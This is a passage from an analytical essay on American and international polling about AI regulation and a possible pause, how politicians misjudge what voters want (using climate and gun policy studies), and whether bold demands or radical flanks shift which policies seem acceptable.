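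That leaves wording as probably the main cause. "Slow the overall pace of AI development" mentions a drawback without a reason to accept it, while "until their safety can be evaluated" gives a reason and an end point. The question formats also differed. Short and Casper asked people how much they supported each proposal, so the other 62% may include many with no firm view, whereas Quinnipiac made people choose among options, two of which involved going slower. To measure the effect of each difference, a pollster would have to put both versions to random halves of one sample.

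Two polls from the same month differed even more on a pause. In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders–Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25% were opposed. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop.

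Both figures can be right, because someone whose first choice is a slowdown may still accept a temporary pause when it is the only proposal offered. Advocates would therefore be wrong to cite the 68% as evidence that most Americans want a pause above all else, and opponents would be wrong to cite the 30% as evidence that most would reject one. For a legislator voting on a bill, what voters will accept usually matters more than what they like best. But the 68% is for two measures together, so it doesn't show how many people would support the pause without the ban.

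Respondents still seem to prefer caution when a question names a rival country. The Fox poll offered a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and only two in ten preferred rapid development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a Change Research poll of 1,741 registered voters in February, described the trade-off more directly, and respondents still tended to choose regulation at the risk of losing America's lead. Losing a lead is abstract, however, and a question that mentioned a falling pension fund or a delayed cancer drug might be a harder test.

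Support also tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination, according to the research that *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews. Some advocates avoid mentioning extinction because they fear sounding strange or distracting people from other harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

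### Opinion in other countries

Support for AI regulation extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) reports a survey in seven countries that asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Average support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest but still substantial in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

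Some people fear that Beijing would never hold back on AI, but the result for China suggests that the Chinese public would not be the obstacle. However, the Chinese government doesn't face competitive elections, and people there may have been endorsing the controls it already imposes on AI. The question is also so general that people could answer 7 whether they wanted deepfakes labelled or superintelligence banned.

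### Whether voters care

The lack of salience that Elmore's advisers pointed to in 2023 might matter more than majority support. Suppose 70% of a senator's 100,000 voters favour a licensing bill and 30% oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents would change their vote because of it, the senator gains 700 votes by backing the bill and loses 1,500.

Recent polls give very different impressions of how much Americans care about AI:

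- **Attention.** In June 2026, 48% of 1,033 registered voters told Narrative Strategies (2026) that they had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs and access.
- **Urgency.** Fox News found in May that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% very urgent.
- **Candidates' plans.** It is essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, according to 81% of the voters in a poll described by Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*.
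- **Rank among issues.** AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about in September, as Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for Semafor.

Only the last of these compared AI with other issues, which matters because people can call any number of issues urgent but have only one vote in each race. AI finished below every other issue on the list, so the ranking gives no support to the idea that Americans now put AI above abortion or guns. The result is more credible because the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat and who had good reason to want AI near the top.

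Three years on, the sceptics are therefore still partly right about salience. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicted that AI would become important in the 2026 midterms. By the summer, voters had heard about it, and data centres featured in several major races. But these polls used different questions, so they can't show how fast, if at all, AI was becoming more important to voters.

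The AI issues that people feel strongly about may also have little to do with a pause. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the 1,000 registered voters surveyed in July by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a local data centre or protecting jobs, without restricting the development of advanced models.

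There is some evidence that frequent voters support AI regulation more strongly. In Verasight's survey, 71% of 2024 primary voters wanted significant regulation, compared with 57% of the whole sample. This gives members of Congress who fear a primary challenge a reason to pay attention to the issue, but it doesn't show that any of these voters would choose a candidate because of AI.

Low salience may be partly self-fulfilling. Voters have little reason to rank an issue highly if candidates rarely disagree about it, and candidates may avoid it because voters rank it low. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while the Democrats and Republicans were each trusted by just over a fifth. A party that took up the issue might win over some of the 39%, or might find that they care more about other issues.

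### From majority opinion to law

Some campaigners treat the polls as a mandate and overstate voters' opposition to AI. In April, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen told lawmakers in its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI’s development and deployment". But in Verasight's survey the same month, 48% thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and 51% expected it to improve their daily lives.

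Government policy often differs from what most people want, even when polls measure opinion correctly. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared 39 policies in American states, on subjects such as abortion, gambling, health care and immigration, with estimates of what the people of each state wanted. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Legislatures still responded to public opinion, since a policy was more likely to exist where more people supported it. They also matched the majority more often on prominent issues.

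This is a reason not to treat 68% support for a pause as anything like a 68% chance of getting one, but it does not show that a pause is infeasible. Lax and Phillips counted what states had done, and a state could lack a popular policy because a powerful industry blocked it or because nobody had campaigned for it. Their study was also about states, whereas a federal bill has to get past the Senate filibuster and the president.

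In April 2026, writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how public support for AI safety could become law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international ban on building superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he remarked that most people seem to dislike the idea of superintelligence, but did not explain how their dislike would produce a ban. Kuperman replied in *Only politics can prevent extinction* that Congress can ignore popular measures for decades. Most Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have wanted to end the Cuban embargo than to keep it, but it is still in place. The government banned chrysotile asbestos only in 2024, long after asbestos was known to cause cancer.

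Kuperman chose these cases because they had stalled, and he concedes that there is little polling on asbestos. Lax and Phillips give a better idea of how common such failures are because they did not select policies that had failed. But Kuperman's explanation, that Congress acts reliably only when members fear losing their seats, fits what Lax and Phillips found about salience. He concludes that advocates should put money and effort into elections, not that they should ask for less. One of his reasons is that the AI industry is already doing the same. Politico reported in the spring that political groups tied to AI and cryptocurrency were spending millions of dollars on competitive races.

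That money could also change what voters think, since opinion on AI has moved quickly before. RMG Research polls published by Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. "Good" led by 48% to 28% in July 2025, but by March 2026 the two were tied at 39%. Opinion that shifted that far against AI in eight months might shift back if the industry ran a long advertising campaign about lost jobs or Chinese dominance.

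The Maryland survey is the best evidence on how support holds up when people hear opposing arguments. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and in the end 79% backed the government test. In a real campaign, though, one side may buy far more airtime, and voters hear the arguments from politicians they already trust or hate.

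Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down by the time Fortune reported the AP-NORC results, but 54% of Republicans in that poll still thought AI was developing too quickly. Their view might change if Trump told them to oppose a particular bill and Democrats were its main sponsors. Pollsters could get closer to those conditions by describing a licensing bill to voters, naming the politicians on each side and asking whether the bill would affect their vote.

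## What politicians think voters want, and what happens when they are corrected

Majority support for an AI bill can sway politicians only if they know about it. Congressional offices can't poll their constituents on every issue, so they judge opinion from letters, phone calls, town halls, local news and what interest groups tell them. To test these judgments, political scientists ask politicians what share of their constituents would agree with a statement, then compare the answers with a survey of those constituents.

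### How far off the guesses are

In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron put such questions to candidates for American state legislatures (*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, 2017). They received 1,803 replies, a response rate of 20.8%, including 685 from people who already held office. The survey of the public used almost the same wording and had 56,200 respondents.

| Statement | Residents who agreed | Politicians' average guess |
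|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Give legal status to illegal immigrants who have worked and paid taxes | 46% | 37% |
| Let employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

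On all seven issues, the politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but Democrats erred in the same direction. The politicians were still roughly right about the differences between districts, giving higher estimates of support for a policy where more constituents supported it.

Sitting legislators and candidates in close races made the same mistakes as everyone else. Voters and non-voters had nearly identical opinions on these issues, so the politicians must have been wrong about the people who vote, too.

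Staff beliefs about what voters want matter as much as politicians' beliefs, because staff advise members of Congress on how to vote. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the most senior policy aides in each office. Of the 101 who answered, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Support for the emissions limits was at least 50% in every district.

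The staff's errors sometimes differed by party. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Only 9.6% of the staff contacted responded, and Democrats were over-represented, so the exact percentages are uncertain. More than 80% of the aides said their constituents' opinions weighed heavily in their advice, so most were trying to follow opinions they often misjudged.

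Politicians in some other countries make the same mistake. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) drew on face-to-face interviews with 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. About three-quarters of those approached in Belgium and Switzerland took part, but only 17% in Canada and 15% in Germany. On average across issues, 81% of the politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. The share was lowest in French-speaking Belgium, at 64%, and highest in Canada, at 92%.

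The main exception was immigration, where Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. The direction of the error can vary by issue and country, so it is risky to assume that politicians underestimate support for AI rules.

### Errors about climate policy

Climate policy and AI regulation both involve accepting costs now to avoid harm later. The largest error in estimating public support comes from the United Nations Environment Assembly, where researchers asked 191 attendees what share of the world's population would say they were willing to give 1% of their income to help fix climate change (Oxford Smith School, *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*, 2025). The average guess was 37%, and the measured figure was 69%. The respondents included politicians, UN staff and at least 24 active negotiators.

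The 69% figure comes from a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents guessed 43%, according to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). The people at the UN meeting knew far more about climate change than the average person, but this did not make their guess more accurate.

In 2024 two German psychologists and their students sent personalised invitations to more than 6,000 elected politicians, including the chancellor. About a quarter replied. The politicians judged fairly accurately how worried the public was about climate change, how much people wanted the government to act, and how much they supported information campaigns, according to Leuphana University of Lüneburg's *Climate Protection* (2025). They underestimated support for taxes and regulation and people's willingness to pay, and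 their errors were largest for the measures likely to cut emissions most. Citizens also underestimated one another's support, but by less.

*What Politicians Think Citizens Think About Climate Action*, by the psychologists Hofmann and Sevincer, reports that politicians from every major party underestimated public support by similar amounts, except those on the far right, who were further off. Hofmann and Sevincer had expected bigger differences between the parties.

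*When Politicians Misread the Public* (Tanase, 2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, tested how accurately 100 British MPs and 611 politicians from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, judged public support for policies. A news report carried by EIC, an energy trade association, gives the size of the errors. The MPs underestimated support for a tax on red meat and dairy by 18 percentage points, for a tax on frequent flyers by about 15, and for grants or loans to insulate homes by 7. The Flemish politicians underestimated support for higher taxes on short flights, and for stopping local authorities from blocking wind farms, by about 25 points each.

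Researchers in Norway asked citizens, 794 local politicians and 1,192 civil servants in central government whether most people or only a minority would support a meat-free day each week in canteens. All three groups underestimated support. After adjustment for age, education and political outlook, the politicians and civil servants were more likely than citizens to think that only a minority was in favour. Civil servants don't have to win elections, so fear of losing votes is unlikely to explain their pessimism.

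The German results suggest that the error grows as measures get stronger. So do the British ones, since the MPs were further off on taxes than on grants. But the Flemish politicians also badly underestimated support for solar subsidies, which cost voters little directly. Among ordinary Americans, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found the largest gap between estimated and actual support for building wind and solar plants on public land. People guessed that 43% supported this, when 80% did. For a carbon tax, which was less popular and so left less room for underestimation, they guessed 37% when 67% supported it.

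### Why the guesses are wrong

Politicians may hear more from some people than others. Broockman and Skovron point out that in 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. Republicans were especially likely to contact Republican politicians, who made the larger errors. Similarly, a former British MP said that if a silent majority supported wind farms and fuel taxes, "these people were mighty quiet".

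Evidence from other countries mostly doesn't support this explanation. When Pilet and colleagues compared people with conservative and liberal views in their four countries, they found no consistent difference in who had contacted a politician, except on pensions. Conservatives might still be more memorable when they get in touch, or more active on the issues politicians notice most, but nobody has shown that either accounts for the errors.

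There is better evidence for contact with organised interests as an explanation, at least in Washington. Congressional aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate about their constituents' views. This could be because aides with skewed views seek out such groups, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, aides treated a letter from a business as more representative of their constituents than a letter from an ordinary constituent. In another, which let aides answer indirectly, about 45% indicated that they had changed their mind about a bill after a group donated to their member's campaign.

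People also tend to assume that others agree with them. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Alexander Furnas found this tendency among government officials, lobbyists and journalists. In Tanase's research, politicians who opposed a climate policy underestimated its support the most. But politicians who favoured a policy also underestimated its support on average, even though projecting their own views should have led them to overestimate it.

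Beliefs about public opinion may also lag behind recent changes in it, as in the simulations by Gavrilets and colleagues. Sparkman and colleagues think this is most likely when the law has not yet changed, because people then see little sign that others have changed their minds. This could matter for AI, since Americans' opinion of it worsened sharply between 2025 and 2026.

A less political explanation is that people are bad at estimating percentages and guess too close to the middle of the scale, which can happen even without a skewed set of contacts. The psychologist Kevin Tiede and colleagues found this pattern in surveys of more than 5,000 Germans and Americans, according to Milligan (2026) in the Carbon Brief article *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*. People overestimated support for unpopular climate policies and underestimated it for popular ones.

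A 2021 German survey fits the same pattern. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues report that 28% of people supported banning sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, while the typical guess was 33%. Support for a tax on the carbon emissions of all goods and services was 41%, and the typical guess was 47%. For a tax on aviation fuel, support was 60% and the typical guess was 53%. Each guess was closer to 50% than actual support was, and people did not generally underestimate support for climate policy.

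Drift towards the middle can explain only some of the politicians' errors. It would explain a guess of 50% when 38% of residents wanted police to question suspected illegal immigrants. It can't explain why the same politicians guessed 37% for legal status when actual support was 46%, because their guess was further from the middle. It also can't explain guesses that land on the wrong side of 50%, such as 39% for an assault rifle ban that 57% supported, or the UN attendees' 37%. Sparkman and colleagues noticed that many Americans' guesses clustered around 50%, as drift would predict, but others clustered around 25%.

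Some of the error may come from asking for a single number. Researchers asked nearly 800 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale, and also to spread 20 tokens along the scale to show where all their constituents stood. The average position of the tokens was much more accurate than the single answer, and it cut the politicians' overestimate of conservatism by about half. Politicians seem to know more about their voters than they convey in answer to a quick survey question. However, the experiment covered general ideology, and politicians who understand their voters' ideology may still misjudge their views on a particular bill.

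### Whether 69% is the right benchmark

People who tell a survey they would give up 1% of their income don't have to follow through. Tiede and colleagues therefore asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and then gave them the chance to do it. Thirty-seven percent said they would, and 4% donated. Participants thought that 34% of the others would say yes, which was close, and that 23% would donate, which was far too high.

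If the same proportion of willing people actually paid worldwide, only about 7% of humanity would contribute, instead of the 69% who say they would. The UN attendees' guess of 37% would then be far too high. They may have been estimating what people would do instead of what they would say.

But 4% is a poor benchmark for a law. The participants had to decide alone and on the spot whether to give to one charity. A tax makes everybody contribute, and someone who sees no point in paying alone may be glad to pay if others must too. Mauro Bertolotti, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Carbon Brief he doubted that such an experiment reproduces how people decide to donate in real life. Tiede also thought more people might have given if they had been given more time and a choice of recipient.

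The most useful figure for a politician is the share of voters who would still back the law after hearing what it would cost them, and Tanase's work comes closest to measuring it. Some members of the British public read a clear description of each policy's personal costs before saying whether they supported it. The MPs knew this and still underestimated support. Their pessimism therefore isn't just a reasonable allowance for voters who haven't considered the costs, although voters might turn against a policy once they had to bear them.

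Changing the wording of a poll question can shift measured public support by about as much as many of these errors. Barnfield and colleagues showed participants poll results with 73% support for taxing aviation fuel, but 60% agreed with the researchers' own version of the question. Ninety percent of Germans said that human activity contributes to global warming, but only 65% agreed that it is the primary cause. A politician who has seen one version of a question could look badly wrong when a researcher asks about another. Errors of 7 or 15 points therefore deserve some caution, even when researchers give politicians and the public the same wording. Errors of around 30 points are harder to attribute to wording.

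Politicians may also care less about what percentage of voters support a policy than about how strongly each side feels. A politician who listens mainly to people who write angry letters may misjudge what the majority wants but still correctly predict how the policy will affect the next election. None of these surveys asked politicians to estimate how many votes a policy would win or lose them, which might be the belief that matters most.

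### Correcting politicians

Politicians sometimes act on what they learn about their voters. In the experiment most encouraging for advocates, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico and gave some state legislators the results for their own districts shortly before a vote. Butler and Nickerson reported in 2011 that these legislators became more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Broockman and Skovron cite this experiment together with others in which a few dozen phone calls from constituents changed how legislators voted.

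In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to visit a website with data on their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% visited it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who visited it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

Kalla and Porter suggest that officials may resist factual information. Another possibility is that officials are busy and get many emails. Because so few legislators read the data, the experiments are better evidence of how hard it is to get their attention than of how the data would affect them if they read it. The result Butler and Nickerson gave legislators may have mattered to them because they could use it in an upcoming vote.

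Corrections can work when politicians read them. In Tanase's Flemish experiment, some politicians saw the real level of support for a few climate policies and then estimated support for others. Their estimates were still about 7 points too low, but they were 10 points higher than those of politicians who had seen nothing, so the politicians had learned something general about the public. Brief prompts to avoid relying on whichever voters came most easily to mind also made Swiss politicians' beliefs more accurate, according to MPSA's *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*. Warning politicians not to assume that voters shared their views did not help them identify the majority's opinion.

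More accurate beliefs are useful to advocates only if politicians then behave differently. Tanase found that British MPs who thought a climate policy was unpopular were less willing to speak up for it, and that Flemish politicians who thought so were less willing to vote for it. Former MPs told her they had not gone further on climate because they thought the public wasn't ready. This reluctance looks very much like the silence in the second step of the loop.

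However, politicians who opposed a policy also underestimated its support the most. An MP who dislikes a meat tax will neither speak up for it nor expect voters to want it, and correcting the MP's estimate of public support would not change that dislike. It is also easier for a former MP to say "the public isn't ready" than "I didn't want to". To rule out personal opposition as the explanation, a researcher would have to correct the estimates of some politicians who already favoured a policy and see whether they became more willing to support it in public than similar politicians whose estimates were not corrected.

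Two experiments on other subjects had different results. The political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting them did not change the politicians' opinions, according to the Niskanen Center. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023) reports a survey experiment with state legislators who vastly overestimated how undemocratic the other party's voters were. Correcting them reduced their own support for undemocratic practices.

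The difference may depend on whether the mistaken belief was the person's reason for acting. Someone who would break the rules only because they fear the other side is about to do so loses that reason when the fear proves false, as with the countries in the stag hunt. A legislator's view of economic policy, however, may not depend on the exact number of struggling constituents. If so, poll results will change the behaviour of politicians who want an AI law but hold back because they fear voters. They will not change the behaviour of those who dislike the law or think the president would veto it.

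### Correcting the public

Barnfield and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learning about public opinion changes judgments of feasibility. In September 2021, shortly before a German federal election, they surveyed 2,801 people and showed half of them a page of real poll results, including the finding that 84% of Germans thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate. Three weeks later, after the election, 2,019 of them answered a second survey.

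<br>

The page had a small but lasting effect on people's estimates of others' support for climate policies. In the second survey, people who had seen it gave estimates 2 to 3 points higher than people who had not. The effect was larger among people whose initial estimates were lowest, reaching about 8 points for the carbon tax.

The researchers measured perceived feasibility by asking participants how likely the German parliament was to pass each of four laws, on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. Seeing the poll results raised the average answer by 0.15 points for a tax on air travel, 0.11 for drastic climate measures and 0.09 for a carbon tax, but made no difference for a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. These effects had faded by the second survey. Seeing the results did not significantly change people's own views on the policies or their plans to live in a greener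 way, even at first.

Feasibility judgments may still respond to polls in other circumstances. Most participants had little to correct, because Germans in this survey did not underestimate support on average. People also probably learned more about what parliament would do from the election held between the two surveys than they could from a page of statistics. And the participants were ordinary citizens, who have less reason than a lobbyist or a senator's aide to track which bills might pass.

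The small effect might have been reasonable. If German governments go against the majority as often as Lax and Phillips found that American states do, people who learn that a tax is more popular than they thought should raise their estimate of its chance of passing only a little. Respondents were also asked whether parliament would pass each law, without being told to assume a full campaign for it.

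Tiede and colleagues tested whether information about other people changed what participants did. They told some participants that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income, told others that only 4% had donated, and told a third group nothing. People who heard the 68% figure were more likely to say they would donate, but there was no clear difference between the groups in how many did. Tiede told Carbon Brief that "just telling people how many people support climate action is likely not enough".

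### What this means for the loop

Politicians often misjudge what voters want, and this is among the best-supported parts of the argument that pessimism about strong laws is self-fulfilling. Researchers have found such errors in several countries and on many issues, among elected politicians, their staff and civil servants. The errors usually make left-leaning or interventionist policies look less popular than they are. Response rates in these studies are often low, but the pattern also appeared in Belgium and Switzerland, where most of the politicians approached took part.

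There is much less evidence that correcting politicians' beliefs about voters would change policy. Politicians would have to notice the information, believe it, conclude that a stronger law is more likely to pass than they thought, and act on that conclusion. Tanase's experiment suggests that politicians can update their beliefs. The German survey found only a brief change in judgments of feasibility, and the clearest case of politicians changing their votes comes from New Mexico. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on such corrections mixed and think corrections work best where people's errors are large.

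Politicians' false beliefs about what voters want could still be preventing strong laws, even if a page of poll results can't correct them. Politicians may need to hear the same message repeatedly, from people they trust, or see a colleague back a strong bill and win re-election. But an organisation that wants Congress to pass a licensing law is unlikely to persuade many members by emailing every office a favourable poll, and calls from a few dozen constituents before a vote may be more effective.

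### What officials think about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who themselves thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

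Fifty-two percent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. These surveys predate the recent AI systems and bills, and they covered local officials, who don't vote on federal licensing. Still, they show that many politicians can change their minds within about a year, including those in the party usually more hostile to regulation.

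The claim that politicians underestimate support for strong AI rules is an inference from other issues, mainly climate change and guns. Hatz and colleagues did not ask the officials what they thought voters wanted, and none of the studies of second-order beliefs described above covered AI.

American officials probably underestimate public support for the most popular AI rules. Support for independent safety standards is so high that anyone whose estimate drifts towards the middle of the scale will guess too low. Congressional aides may also take what AI companies tell them as a guide to what constituents think. If American officials are like German ones, they may judge support for disclosure fairly well but underestimate support for letting the government block a model. They would then think voters want light regulation even if voters were equally happy with strong regulation, as the Maryland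 survey suggests they are for AI used in decisions about people's lives.

The inference is weaker for a pause. Poll results on slowing or stopping AI development vary so much that an aide's guess of 50% could be too high or too low. AI also doesn't divide the parties as cleanly as gun control does, so it is harder to say which errors about it would count as conservative. Politicians may also have learned what voters think from the wide coverage of AI polls in 2026, although the UN attendees' guesses suggest that experts can miss even a well-publicised finding.

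A researcher could settle much of this with one survey. She would ask voters and congressional staff the same question about a licensing bill, and ask the staff to guess how voters answered. A random half of the staff would then see the real result for their own state or district. All the staff would estimate how likely the bill was to pass with a full campaign behind it, and say what they would advise their member to do. Congress publishes the names of each bill's sponsors, so the researcher could later check whether members whose staff had seen the result were more likely to sponsor the bill.

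## Whether bold demands change which policies seem acceptable

Some advocates hope that openly asking for a pause or a ban would move the Overton window. A moderate proposal may look milder beside an extreme one, which psychologists call a *contrast effect*. People may express a view more freely once they hear others express it, a process called *normalisation*. A movement's more extreme groups may raise or lower support for its moderate groups, which sociologists call the *radical flank effect*. People also tend to adjust their opinions to what they expect to happen, so a policy may gain support once it looks inevitable. These mechanisms overlap, but they don't all help the person making the demand.

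### Contrast between proposals

In *Centrist by Comparison* (2017), the political scientist Gabor Simonovits reported six survey experiments on how extreme proposals affect moderate ones. All participants compared a moderate liberal policy with a moderate conservative one, and some also saw an extreme option. The extreme option made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Participants' own positions on the issue did not change.

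For example, suppose a voter rates AI laws from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules she can imagine), and her own view is 5. She rates voluntary standards 2 and licensing 9, so she prefers the standards, which are 3 points from her view, while licensing is 4 points away. Then she hears about a proposal to ban advanced AI permanently, and licensing seems less strict to her, closer to a 7. Licensing is now only 2 points from her view, so she prefers it to the standards, although her own view is still 5.

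Contrast between two proposals helps only the more moderate one. An advocate who demands a pause may therefore make licensing more popular, but someone has to demand something stronger to make a pause look moderate, such as the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. Opponents of regulation can use the same tactic. A weak federal disclosure law may look like a sensible compromise next to a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

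The effect was larger in some of Simonovits's samples than in others, and he could not tell whether this was because of people's politics or how carefully they took surveys. His respondents also saw all the options side by side, whereas many voters will hear about a ban without hearing about the licensing bill it is supposed to help.

### Making a view easier to express

In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) tested whether people speak more freely when they think others agree with them. Their experiment involved 1,600 people in Pittsburgh. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won the city's county and Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area, so the researchers could truthfully tell participants that either candidate had won locally. After doing so, they offered each participant a dollar for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Half the participants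 knew their choice would stay anonymous, and the other half thought that people from their area might see it.

| Share who authorised the donation | Anonymous | Visible to others |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Hearing that Trump had won removed people's reluctance to donate publicly but did not clearly change private donations. It also raised their average estimate of the share of local voters with anti-immigrant views from 43% to 50%. In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and one of the donors. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, probably because those donors might only have been trying to fit in.

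Winning seats in parliament can have a similar effect. Voters for radical-right parties often hide their choice, and surveys taken after elections capture only about 80% of these parties' official vote. Valentim's *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (2021) compared parties that narrowly passed the legal threshold for entering parliament with parties that narrowly missed it. If a party got in, four or five more out of every ten of its voters admitted voting for it. (A summary on an LSE blog gives three or four.) Valentim also found that after the UK Independence Party won its first seat, having run in several earlier elections, two more out of every ten of its voters were willing to tell an interviewer they had voted for it.

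The difference was greater among people interviewed longer after the election. Valentim takes this as a sign that people learned gradually from the party's presence in parliament that its views had become acceptable, instead of reacting at once to the vote count. In a later book, *The normalization of the radical right*, Valentim (2024) argues that radical-right behaviour has increased across Western democracies although the number of people with radical-right views has not.

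Normalisation can spread any view, whether support for a pause or opposition to all AI rules. But the view must already have hidden supporters, because people in these studies revealed opinions they already held. Most voters already tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down, so the hidden supporters of strong rules are more likely to be among elites. Karnofsky, for instance, did not say publicly that he would favour a global pause until after Leahy and Alfour had complained about such silences.

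In both studies, people learned about an election result, either that a candidate had won locally or that a party had entered parliament, which is more persuasive than learning that one campaigner held a view. A closer match in AI policy would be a candidate who campaigned for a pause and won, or a pause bill with many sponsors in Congress. A bold statement by a single advocacy group gives a nervous colleague much less reason to think that speaking up is safe.

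### Radical flanks

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea of radical flank effects in 1984 in research on the American civil rights movement. He studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he concluded that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organisations and that white donors gave moderate groups such as the NAACP more money. Many people had thought that Black radicals provoked a white backlash that hurt everyone in the movement.

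Who counts as radical depends on the comparison. According to Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, Haines classed Martin Luther King's organisation as radical. But Resilience's *How Bill McKibben’s Radical Idea of Fossil-Fuel Divestment Transformed the Climate Debate* (2017) uses King as an example of a moderate, whose message seemed milder once Malcolm X entered the debate.

Donations are a better measure than opinions in one respect, because donors had to give something up. But donors may have given more because they sympathised more with the cause, whatever the radicals did. Some may also have funded moderates to weaken the radicals. Radical groups also sometimes appear because moderates are already succeeding and drawing all the attention, which would produce the same pattern in the records.

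#### Radical tactics and radical demands

To separate cause from coincidence, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Its demand was either moderate (phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years) or radical (end all use of fossil fuels within a year). Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. These are the average ratings out of 100:

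| First group's demand | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, and people's stated willingness to sign its petitions or attend its events, by about 4 points each on average. Radical demands had no significant effect on either. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand led people to identify more with the moderate group, but not to support it more.

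The first group itself lost support when either its tactics or its demands were radical. In the animal rights experiment, its average rating fell from 3.9 to 3.0 when it used radical tactics, and from 4.5 to 2.5 when it demanded an end to all use of animals for food. Support for the wider cause did not change.

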